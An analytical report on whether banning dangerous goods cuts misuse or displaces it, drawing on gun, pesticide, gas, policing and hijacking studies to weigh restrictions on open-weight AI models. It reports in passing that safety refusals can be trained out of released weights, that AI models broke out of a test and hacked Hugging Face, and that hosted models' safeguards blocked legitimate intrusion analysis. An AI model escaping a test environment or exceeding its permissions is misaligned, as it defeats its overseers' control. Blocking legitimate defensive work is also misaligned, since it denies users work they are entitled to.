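# Do Restrictions on Dangerous Goods Reduce Misuse or Displace It? Evidence from Guns, Drugs and Digital Goods, Applied to Open AI Models

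## What is the argument against restricting open models?

Opponents of laws that restrict dangerous goods commonly argue that people who obey the law lose the good, while people who mean harm get it anyway or do the same harm with something else. Gun owners' groups have made this argument against gun control for decades, and critics of drug prohibition make their own version of it. In 2026 it became one of the main objections to restricting open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, alter and run. The argument can be tested against a long record of bans, licences and seizures for guns and drugs, but only a short one for AI. The older cases help only to the extent that AI models resemble guns and drugs.

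### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model produces useful output, so they encode what the model has learned (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute of 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with the weights, ordinary software and enough computing power can run the model.

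The owner of a hosted model keeps that file on its own servers. Users send requests through an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) and get only the answers back. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, thinks the owner is best placed to catch abuse because it handles all the traffic and sees how people open accounts, how they pay and what patterns their queries follow. It can also refuse a request or close an account.

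The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file. Masnick (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that small models run on a personal computer and large ones on rented cloud machines. Most of the leading Chinese developers also sell hosted access, so the same model can be available both as a download and as a hosted service. The download is free, but running the model costs money. Fortune (2026) noted at K3's launch that companies using open models often need more technical skill and have to rent AI chips.

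Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot get them back. Every copy is complete and works without the developer, so deleting the original from a website doesn't affect the copies. Nobody knows where all the copies are, and Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, points out that no central source of data shows how far open models have spread. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that a person with the weights can train the refusals away, in some cases within minutes. It gives the example of Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that the refusals were gone but not that the instructions would have worked in a laboratory.

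### The dispute of summer 2026

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* says the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models. Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) first reported that US officials were again weighing limits on Chinese models. Officials had considered several measures the year before. One would have put Chinese labs on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom American firms may not export without a licence. Another would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues who feared the measures would harm innovation had blocked them all, but some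 of those colleagues had since left. Officials then accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of an American model, Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied this.

The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed first, and by 3 August more than 270 signatories had joined. They argued that open weights widen access to AI, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that prohibition would be the wrong response because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. A separate group of about 200 smaller firms argued in its own letter, quoted in The Week's *AI*, that restricting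 access "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American startups.

Anthropic, which sells only hosted models, did not sign. On 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and did not want one now.

No ban on Chinese open models followed. The White House's voluntary framework for AI developers left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou (2026) observed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that in November officials were discussing a much milder measure, requiring US companies to disclose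 that they use Chinese models.

### "Only outlaws will have guns"

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes in order to disagree, objects that "once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." An American ban, he says, would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights.

Peng's argument is harder to answer than it may look, because it does not assume that misusers are clever or well connected. Downloading a file takes neither skill nor contacts. A person who evades a national gun law has to bring a gun into the country, but someone running a model abroad can attack American computers without being subject to the American rule. Stout adds that copies cost almost nothing to make and already exist all over the world, so a ban would burden research and cheap defensive uses and give a few US firms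 a legally protected market.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that this is the old argument that "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." Governments around the world banned guns anyway, MacCarthy writes, and public safety improved greatly. They also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, even though only lawbreakers then deal in them. MacCarthy also doubts that misusers could get a banned model so easily, because the law can reach many of the sites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. A ban would push a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

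MacCarthy asserts the claim about guns without arguing for it, but it is an empirical claim that research on gun laws can test. The comparison with abuse images is weaker, because possessing those images is itself part of the harm, unlike possessing a model. The remark about ordinary users comes close to conceding Peng's point, since Peng thinks they are the people who would bear the burden. It works as a reply only if some would-be misusers are ordinary users who would do harm with a model that is one click away but would not look for it on a criminal forum. The number of such people is central to the dispute.

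Gun-rights supporters use the comparison with guns to argue against restricting AI. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a newsletter issue from an American gun-rights group, treats AI as the next frontier of the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms. The group holds that dangerous technology should be decentralised and that its good uses will counteract the bad ones. This is mainly an argument about liberty. Someone who accepts it could oppose even restrictions that worked perfectly, so evidence about displacement (harm that moves elsewhere because of a restriction) will not settle it, whereas Peng's objection depends on such evidence.

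### Restricting use and restricting release

Amodei makes much the same argument as Peng about a ban on business use. In its reply, Anthropic calls misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks a serious concern, and grants that open weights may raise the risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But it argues that stopping US businesses from using the models would not reduce that risk, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

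In the same text Amodei calls for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. This is consistent because a ban on use comes after the file has spread and binds only those who obey it, while a release rule applies when one company still holds the only copy. If that company withholds the file, nobody can download it, including people who would ignore a ban. To show that a release rule is futile, an opponent must instead show that another developer beyond the rule's reach will soon publish an equally dangerous model.

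That premise is not far-fetched, and Amodei partly concedes it by saying that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government's support, to be effective. MacCarthy argues that tests are also ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail. If a foreign developer publishes such a model anyway, the resulting ban applies only to its use, and Peng's objection applies again. Just Security's proposal has the same problem. It would let regulators withdraw a model from the American market when later tests reveal a flaw, which could stop its sale and lawful use, but copies would remain. So "restricting open models" covers at least two policies with different prospects, and evidence against one may not apply to the other.

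Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and that Replit, another signatory, builds its products on other companies' models. None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google, which do, signed only after the press reported their absence. Forlini suspects that OpenAI signed because it feared that officials would decide which models a company may offer, as they had in effect done in June when they forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. A ban on Chinese open models would remove cheap competitors to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei acknowledges that it would protect US AI companies from competition but denies that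 this was ever the aim. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. These interests are a reason to check each party's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

### Three claims in one

The objection usually arrives as a single sentence, but it contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

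1. Misusers get the restricted good anyway, by theft, smuggling, a black market or a foreign supplier. This is evasion.
2. Those who cannot get it do equal harm by other means. This is substitution.
3. The cost of the restriction falls on compliant users, the people who obey it.

Peng asserts that misusers will evade restrictions and that restrictions have costs, but does not mention substitution. The smaller firms did not mention it either in their sentence about proliferation. The conclusion that a restriction achieves nothing holds only if nearly all misusers either evade it or find a substitute. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people would each do the same harm with a model. If 70 get the model despite a restriction, and 20 of the other 30 find something that serves them equally well, then the claims about evasion and substitution are both largely true, but the restriction still prevents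 a tenth of the harm.

The ten are presumably casual misusers, who give up when the means of harm require more money, time or risk. Determined misusers will accept much more of all three, and if one of them can cause a catastrophe, the harm that remains could be far greater than the harm prevented. For a kind of abuse that many people commit on a whim, the restriction could prevent more harm than remains. The same restriction might therefore greatly reduce one danger while barely affecting another.

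How much misuse shifts to other tools depends on how well those tools work. Someone who can't get an open-weight model might try to trick a hosted one, use an older downloaded model or use a search engine. If those work nearly as well, the restricted model added little danger. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk, meaning the harm a technology makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. An opponent of restrictions who says that misusers will just use something else is therefore also saying that the restricted model's marginal risk is low.

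The claim that restrictions burden lawful users is the easiest to believe, but it supports the argument least by itself, because nearly every restriction burdens them somewhat. Whether the burden is too great depends on how much harm the restriction prevents, which in turn depends on evasion and substitution.

### How weights differ from guns and drugs

The most obvious difference between guns and model weights is that weights can be copied. A smuggler takes a new risk with each gun he brings in, and that risk raises the price, whereas a single leaked or published set of weights is enough to supply everyone. This supports the evasion claim, though less strongly for the largest models, which cost money to run even if the weights are free. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights would fill about 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer, so most people who want to run it will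 have to rent machines.

Drug users run out and have to buy again. A high price or an arrest can prevent any of these purchases, and a large seizure can leave a market short for a while. Guns are durable but still need ammunition, while model weights never run out. Newer models do overtake them, however. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. A rule that held back new releases would leave misusers with ageing models, but a model already good enough for a particular harm stays good enough until defences improve.

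Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the United States can restrict how Americans use these models much more easily than it can restrict their publication. Many illegal drugs also come from abroad, but they have to cross a border in a vehicle or a parcel. The Chinese government has more direct power over the models' release than the US government does. In October it proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) treated the proposal as a signal that China could cut off the outflow of models, though it was not yet doing so.

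Open models have many lawful uses, so the burden that restrictions place on lawful users is a stronger objection here than it is for heroin, and perhaps closer to what it is for guns. In one week of June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, all came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026). Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Some lawful use is defensive. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Uren recounts that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted frontier models, their safeguards blocked the work, because the requests contained real attack commands and the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through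 a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

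## How is displacement measured?

The claims about evasion and substitution fit into one formula. Count the harm that misusers did with a good before the restriction as 1. Afterwards a share e of them evade it, and each does g times as much harm with the illicit version as with the original. The remaining share, 1 − e, can't get the good. Of these people, a share s turn to a substitute that does h times the original harm, and the others give up. The net reduction R, meaning the share of the original harm that is still gone after adding the displaced harm back in, is then:

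R = 1 − e·g − (1 − e)·s·h

Suppose 1,000 misusers would each commit one harmful act without a restriction. Forty per cent evade the restriction and do as much harm as before (e = 0.4, g = 1). Half of the other 600 find a substitute (s = 0.5) that does 60% of the original harm (h = 0.6). The evaders still commit 400 acts, and the 300 substituters do as much harm as 180 original acts, so the restriction reduces total harm by the equivalent of 420 acts. If the substitute is instead twice as harmful, those 300 people do as much harm as 600 original acts, and total harm is unchanged. If 70% of the 600 turn to this worse substitute, total harm rises by 24%.

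| Share who substitute (s) | Harm of substitute (h) | Acts with the restricted good | All harmful acts | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 400 | 700 | 580 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 400 | 820 | 1,240 |

A researcher who counted only acts with the restricted good would report a 60% fall in every row. Counting all harmful acts would still miss the rise in harm in the last row, because the number of acts fell there.

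When the illicit version is as harmful as the legal one (g = 1), the formula simplifies to (1 − e)(1 − s·h). Evasion then shrinks the benefit, but only substitution can turn it into a loss, and only if s·h is greater than 1. Model weights should have a g close to 1, since a copied file works like the original. Bootleg liquor that poisons its drinkers has a g above 1. If g were 2.5 in the example above, evasion alone would cancel the whole benefit.

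A restriction is worthwhile only if the harm it averts exceeds its total cost to lawful users. If each of the 1,000 acts does $10,000 of damage, averting 420 of them is worth $4.2 million. With 100,000 lawful users, the restriction is worthwhile if it costs each of them less than $42, but with 10 million users the limit is 42 cents. Enforcement costs lower these limits, and so does any harm that lawful users would have prevented with the good, as Hugging Face did when it used an open model to analyse an intrusion into its systems.

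### Why casual misusers stop first

Economists measure how buyers respond to price with the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by 5%. An hour of searching, a background check or a risk of arrest also deters buyers, so a restriction can act like a price rise even if the good itself stays free.

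Every misuser will put up with only so much trouble to get the good. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 would give up if getting it took more than an hour, 300 would give up after a week, and 100 would keep trying for months. A restriction that adds a day of trouble stops the 600 casual misusers, and adding two more days stops nobody else. The remaining 400 are, on average, far more determined than the original group, so a police officer who meets only them may conclude that the restriction stopped no one.

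Elasticity describes purchases, though, and purchases fall both when people quit and when they switch to a substitute. Demand usually responds more strongly to price when a close substitute is available, so a steep fall in the use of a restricted good may reflect heavy substitution. Checking this requires a separate count of harm.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Official statistics don't contain e or s. Researchers usually see only how much harm followed a restriction and must estimate how much would have occurred without it. Comparing the years before and after is not enough, because crime also rises and falls for other reasons.

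The most common remedy, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an unaffected place from the change in the affected one. Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 150 in a city with a new restriction, and from 200 to 180 in a similar city without one. The restriction is estimated to have prevented 30 burglaries, since the number would probably have fallen by 20 anyway. This is right only if burglaries would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the restriction. Researchers check whether the two cities had similar trends in earlier years. Similar trends are reassuring, but they don't prove that the pattern would have continued.

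Criminologists often turn the same four numbers into a ratio, as Braga and Weisburd do in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (2020). They multiply the "before" count in the treated place by the "after" count in the comparison place, then divide by the product of the other two counts. In the burglary example, the treated city had 150 burglaries instead of the expected 180, a fall of 17%. The ratio is 1.2, which is easy to misread as a 20% fall. The choice of measure can matter more than this misreading. From the same set of studies, Braga and Weisburd get an 8% fall in crime with an older measure and 16% with the ratio.

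Often no single place makes a good comparison, so researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected places, such as 60% of one state and 40% of another. They choose the weights so that the mix closely tracks the affected state in the years before the law, and treat the gap that opens afterwards as the law's effect. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeat the exercise for states that passed no law and see how often a gap that large appears. The method can't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed only in that state at the same time.

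Displacement can bias both methods. If ten burglaries move from the treated area to the comparison area, the total stays the same. But burglaries fall by ten in one area and rise by ten in the other, so a difference-in-differences analysis would wrongly show that the restriction prevented 20. *Civilianized safety practitioners reduce crime and disorder*, an evaluation of civilian safety workers at San Francisco intersections, addresses this risk by repeating its analysis without the neighbouring intersections in the comparison pool. This removes the double counting, but the ten displaced burglaries would still look prevented unless researchers also measured crime in the neighbouring streets.

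A study that counts only harm by the restricted means also misses harm that moves to another method, so it has to measure total harm as well. If a gun law prevents 100 shootings but stabbings rise by 60, the net reduction is 40 attacks. Research on suicide and terrorism faces the same problem. But totals are noisy. If a city's assaults vary by several hundred from year to year, a fall of 40 can't be detected, while a fall of 100 shootings may be clear because shootings are much less common. A finding of "no effect on total violence" may simply mean that the study was too weak to detect one.

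An experiment in St. Louis checked both. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) describes how police there increased patrols at places with a lot of gun violence. Gun assaults fell where officers also took enforcement action on their own initiative. The researchers found no rise in assaults without guns, in crime when the patrols were off duty, or in crime on the surrounding streets. But only eight places received the added enforcement, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest shift.

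### When the average hides the worst cases

The formula treats all misusers as equally harmful. Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 would each do one unit of harm and the last would do 10,000. A restriction that averts 42% of the ordinary harm but misses the last person reduces total harm by less than 4%. A restriction that stops only that person prevents one act in 1,000 but removes 91% of the harm. Measuring the reduction in harm correctly requires weighting e and s by how much harm each person would do.

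A milder version of this appears in police data. In a trial in the West Midlands of England, which Braga and colleagues include in their review, calls about street crime and antisocial behaviour fell by 14% in the treated places relative to the others, but the Crime Harm Index, which accounts for the severity of offences, rose. In a similar trial in Peterborough, also in England, however, crime fell by 39% and its severity, measured in days of imprisonment, also fell.

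Neither trial provides evidence about catastrophes, and it is hard to see how any trial could. Suppose a restriction halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through twenty years without one rises from 67% to 82%, so twenty years without a disaster is the likely result with or without the restriction. Estimates for such events therefore have to come from studying what the few people capable of causing them could do and how they would react to a restriction.

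### What happened when police concentrated on one place

Criminologists have tested for displacement many times in studies of policing. Putting many police on a street corner makes crime there riskier, though it doesn't restrict a good, and critics have long predicted that offenders will just move nearby.

*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, 2010) describes a project in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was the first the team knew of with displacement as its main outcome. The researchers chose one area with concentrated drug and violent crime and another with concentrated prostitution, then monitored the surrounding blocks during police crackdowns. Braga and colleagues report that observed prostitution fell by 45% in the prostitution area and drug crime fell by 58% in the other. Nearby blocks also improved, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, and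 arrested offenders said in interviews that they had not moved there. The evidence is unusually detailed, but it comes from two sites that the researchers compared with citywide trends, without random assignment.

In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. The 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement contained 574 separate checks. Displacement appeared in about a quarter of these checks, and improvement beyond the target in about another quarter. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they recorded whether evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which is a low bar, and the numbers are only a general guide. The tally also doesn't measure how much crime moved.

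Later reviews pooled the sizes of the effects. In 40 tests of hot spots policing, which concentrates police on small places with a lot of crime, Braga and colleagues found that 29 leaned towards improvement nearby and 11 towards displacement. Only one of the 11 was statistically significant. For policing aimed at disorder, such as public drinking or derelict buildings, Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, sorted 30 tests by what the original researchers had reported:

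- 14 found only improvement nearby
- 10 found neither improvement nor displacement
- 3 found a mixture
- 3 found only displacement

Braga and colleagues pooled the 22 tests with usable data and reported that crime in nearby areas fell by 24% relative to areas near the comparison sites. This is the misreading described above, because their ratio of 1.24 means a fall of about 19%. That is still a large benefit for places the police had not targeted.

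There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Braga has run several of the trials himself, as the 2019 review discloses. The average effect on crime in the targeted places in that review was more than three times as large in journal articles as in unpublished and other "grey" reports, though the grey reports also showed a reduction. The evidence for improvement nearby is also weaker for larger areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of areas larger than hot spots, concludes that displacement is uncommon there. But its pooled analysis of the 20 studies with enough data found no significant sign of either displacement or diffusion, according to a summary in *A location discrete choice model of crime*.

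In the only significant case of displacement in the 2019 review, policing still reduced crime overall. Philadelphia police put foot patrols on 60 violent hot spots for 12 weeks, and violent street crime there fell by 23%. Some of it moved to the surrounding streets, but after subtracting what moved, the researchers counted 53 violent crimes prevented. Something similar seems to have happened with roadside checks for drunk drivers in India, where some drivers took other routes but deaths in night-time accidents fell by 25%. Displacement cancels a benefit only when it is nearly complete, and in most of these studies it was far from complete.

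### The exception in Bogotá

A much larger experiment poses the most serious challenge to this record. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city of Bogotá, which randomly assigned 1,919 streets to extra policing, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both or neither. For eight months, police increased patrols on 756 of these streets from about 92 to 169 minutes a day. The researchers also followed nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

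The programme prevented an estimated 100 or so reported crimes on the treated streets. Crime rose slightly on the surrounding streets, and because there were so many of them, the best estimate for the whole city is an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2%. The margin of error includes zero, so the programme may not have increased crime overall, but the results appear to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2–3%.

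Property crime accounted for the increase, rising by about 990 reported crimes, while violent crime fell by 177. The fall in violent crime could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of crime is statistically significant. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who needs money will try another street, whereas someone who would have lashed out in a quarrel may not do so once the moment has passed. This fits the distinction between determined and casual misusers. However, it is an interpretation after the fact, and plenty of violence, such as robbery, also has a lasting motive.

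They also suggest why earlier studies missed this. The median hot spots study had fewer than 30 places in each group, and some researchers looked only one or two blocks away, or only after the extra policing had ended. Small increases in crime over a wide area would not show up in such studies. Braga and colleagues object that many of Bogotá's experimental streets were next to each other, so the treatment probably affected the comparison group too, and that the crime categories mixed violent and property offences. Blattman's team tried to address the first objection by sorting comparison streets by their distance from treated ones. The Bogotá results make it unsafe to assume that the earlier findings hold when a programme covers a whole city, though they don't overturn those findings.

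### Displacement that nobody looked for

Nearly all these studies looked for crime that moved a short distance. Offenders can also change the time, the target, the method or the kind of crime, and researchers checked for these changes far less often. Even in the 2019 review, 32 of the 78 tests of hot spots policing included no check for displacement. Barr and Pease, whom Braga and colleagues quote, argued that if displacement were complete, some of it would always fall outside the areas and crimes under study or be indistinguishable from normal variation. They concluded that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue." The warning is fair, but taken literally it would make the displacement claim impossible to disprove. Researchers can at least rule out the most likely form of displacement, which for street crime is movement to nearby streets.

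It isn't clear what the equivalent of a neighboring street would be for AI models. A drug dealer who leaves his corner has to find new customers, perhaps on someone else's territory, and that difficulty is part of why so little crime moved in Jersey City. Someone using an AI model can switch to another within minutes. A comparable study would have to follow misusers across models and borders, without police records that count the misuse.

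## If one method of harm is removed, do people use another?

Researchers can measure substitution most directly in suicide statistics. Governments have several times made one common method much scarcer or less deadly while leaving the others alone. Because death records cover every method, researchers can measure both the fall in deaths from that method and any rise in deaths from others. The same formula applies here, although people in crisis are not misusers in the way a gunman is.

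### When British gas stopped being poisonous

The gas piped into British homes was poisonous until the 1960s, when suppliers began to replace it with much safer gas, mainly to cut costs. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) followed suicide rates by age and sex in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. Suicides by gas fell steeply in every group, in step with the toxicity of the gas. Kreitman thought neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced that pattern. But suicides by other methods generally rose, and in some groups they rose markedly.

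*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies, includes figures that show how much of the fall in gas suicides was offset by this rise in other methods. Of every 100 suicides in England and Wales in 1962–63, 43 were by gas and 57 by other methods. By 1970–71, after allowing for population growth, the equivalent figures were 7 and 60. Total suicides had fallen by a third, and the rise in other methods had offset only about 8% of the fall in gas suicides. Another comparison in the review puts the rise in other methods at 28% rather than 5%, which would have offset roughly 40% of the fall in gas suicides but still left total suicides substantially lower.

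Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, used the episode to support situational crime prevention. They reasoned that if removing an opportunity can prevent even suicide, it should prevent some crimes too.

Other countries also made their gas safer, with less encouraging results. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 95% but total suicides fell by only 10%, because a rise in suicides by other methods offset about three-quarters of the drop. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared, but total suicides rose by 31%.

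In the Netherlands, suicides by other methods rose by two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched methods, most of the rise would need another explanation, so the Dutch figures don't prove that restrictions are useless, though they may appear to. In Belgium, the rise was nearly ten times the fall. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, conclude that the increases in Scotland and the Netherlands coincided with the change of gas but were not caused by it. This is convincing for the Netherlands but less certain for Scotland, where the rise was smaller than the fall and switching could in principle account for all of it.

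Reviewers still disagree about whether people switched to other methods. Lim and colleagues attribute the rises in suicide by other methods to longer historical trends. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of 20 reviews covering 179 studies, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) see evidence of some substitution, because suicides by other methods rose in eight of the countries with usable data and fell in only two. The data fit both explanations, since nobody knows how many people in those countries would have died by other methods if the gas had stayed poisonous.

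### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and about 80% of the deaths were by pesticide. The government banned the most toxic products in stages between 1984 and 1998. According to figures collected by Lim and colleagues, the suicide rate fell by more than half between 1995 and 2005.

Better data exist for a later round of bans, phased in between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records of suicides by method. From 2011 to 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, while suicides by other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1. The total fell from 18.3 to 14.3, which suggests that very few people switched to another method.

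But suicides by other methods had been declining before the bans, and that decline stopped. Knipe and colleagues therefore also compared the later years with a projection of the 2001–2010 trend. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than projected, 394 more by other methods and 495 fewer overall. (The three estimates come from separate models, so they don't add up exactly.) On this comparison, the increase in other methods offset about 42% of the fall in pesticide suicides, instead of 5%. The paper's text puts that increase at 645 deaths, but its table gives 394, which fits the overall estimate much better.

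The right figure depends on whether the earlier decline would have continued for another five years, which the study could not check against a comparison country. The net benefit is less sensitive to such choices. Total suicides in 2015 were 14% below the trend, or 26% below it if the count starts in 2008, when the bans began. Some groups may have benefited more than others. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* credits the bans with helping to reduce suicide among young men and older women, but young women still had the highest rate of any female age group.

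Lawful users don't seem to have lost much. Average rice yields rose over the period, although a national average for one crop is a crude measure of farmers' losses.

Results elsewhere vary. South Korea banned a widely used pesticide in 2011–12, and by 2013 pesticide suicides had fallen by 49% and total suicides by 13%. In Taiwan, pesticide suicides fell by two-thirds between 1987 and 2010, yet the overall suicide rate was higher in 2010 than in 1987. Many other influences on suicide can change in 23 years, so the Taiwanese comparison is weaker evidence of the bans' effect than the Korean one.

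### Fewer army guns in Swiss homes

Swiss militia soldiers keep their army guns at home between training courses. A reform between March 2003 and February 2004 cut the army from about 400,000 to 200,000 soldiers, mainly by discharging men at 33 instead of 43. It also raised the fee for buying the gun at the end of service and added a licence requirement.

Reisch and colleagues (2013), in *Change in Suicide Rates in Switzerland Before and After Firearm Restriction*, used data from the eight years before the reform to forecast suicides among men aged 18 to 43, then compared the forecast with nearly five years of later data. Firearm suicides were 2.64 per 100,000 below the forecast, and suicides by other methods were 0.48 above it. The overall rate was therefore 2.16 lower than forecast, or about 30 fewer deaths a year. The combined rise in other methods could be due to chance, though one method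 did increase significantly. Suicide rates did not change significantly among women of the same age or men aged 44 to 53, whom the reform hardly affected, so a general improvement in the nation's mental health is unlikely to explain the fall.

Reisch and colleagues say that other methods offset 22% of the reduction in firearm suicides. That figure seems to be the rise in suicides by other methods as a share of the net fall in suicides. As a share of the fall in firearm suicides, the rise is 18%.

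The fall in suicides lasted throughout the follow-up, and it came from a fairly mild restriction. *Suicide in Switzerland* estimates that the reform removed only about a fifth of army-issued guns, because many men who left the army kept theirs. Swissinfo's *Easy access to army guns said to increase Swiss suicide rate* describes a later analysis, which found that male suicide fell by 8% after the reform.

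The table gives the share of the fall in the restricted method that a rise in other methods offset, using the figures above.

| Restriction | Comparison | Share offset |
|---|---|---|
| Safer gas, England and Wales | 1970–71 with 1962–63 | 8% |
| Safer gas, Scotland | 1975 with 1962 | 77% |
| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka | 2015 with 2011 | 5% |
| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka | 2015 with the earlier trend | 42% |
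| Fewer army guns, Switzerland | 2004–08 with the earlier trend | 18% |

### Why many people do not switch

If substitution explains the whole rise in other methods, the last column equals s·h from the formula, where s is the share of people who switch and h is the relative harm of the method they switch to. Death records don't show s and h separately, so an s·h of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of people switched to an equally deadly method, or that two-fifths switched to a method half as deadly.

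For suicide, s and h are both probably low. Suicidal crises are usually short. According to *Suicide in Switzerland*, nearly half of people who survive an attempt say they decided less than ten minutes beforehand, and the great majority never try again. Survivors may have been less determined than those who died, but these figures suggest that a delay can be enough to prevent a suicide. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* adds that many people seem to prefer one particular method and do not readily consider another, which also keeps s down. If the restricted method was among the deadliest, more of those who do switch will survive, which lowers h.

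The evidence is broad but often poor. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of their 20 reviews critically low in quality. They find good support for pesticide bans and much weaker support for firearm restrictions, which researchers have studied mostly in the United States. A finding of "no displacement" can also be consistent with a large rise in deaths elsewhere. One pooled analysis of seven studies of physical barriers at particular sites found no significant rise in deaths at other sites, but its best estimate was a 46% rise, with a margin of error from a 16% fall to a rise of more than 150%. Another review found that deaths rose by 44% at nearby sites but fell by much more at the protected ones.

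### Hijackers and metal detectors

An opponent of restrictions can accept all the evidence so far and still object that how people act in a ten-minute crisis is little guide to how someone who has planned an attack for months would act. A planner has time to look for another method and a reason to keep looking. He may also belong to a group that can supply weapons and people for whichever plan is still possible. We can't answer this objection with the suicide studies, because most of the acts they count did not involve this kind of planning.

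Airport security is a better test. There were 124 hijackings and attempted hijackings of American airliners between 1968 and 1972. From January 1973 airlines had to search every passenger and carry-on bag for weapons, and there were 11 in the nearly four years that followed. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, fitted a model to the years before screening. It predicted that there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings without screening if hijackers' chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level.

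Other measures may have caused some of that fall. The United States and Cuba, the usual destination, agreed in February 1973 to return or punish hijackers. Hijacking might also have been a fad that was ending anyway, since it declined abroad too. Landes checked this and found that American arrest rates and sentences did not predict foreign hijackings, which they would have done if their link to American hijackings were a coincidence.

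Screening cost about 26 cents per passenger, not counting time spent in queues. That comes to between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, depending on how much of the drop in hijackings is attributed to the treaty. Landes calculated that screening was worth this cost only if a hijacking did the average passenger on board at least $77,000 of harm, or $219,000 on less favourable assumptions. The burden on each lawful passenger was tiny, but there were so many passengers that the total was hard to justify by the number of hijackings alone.

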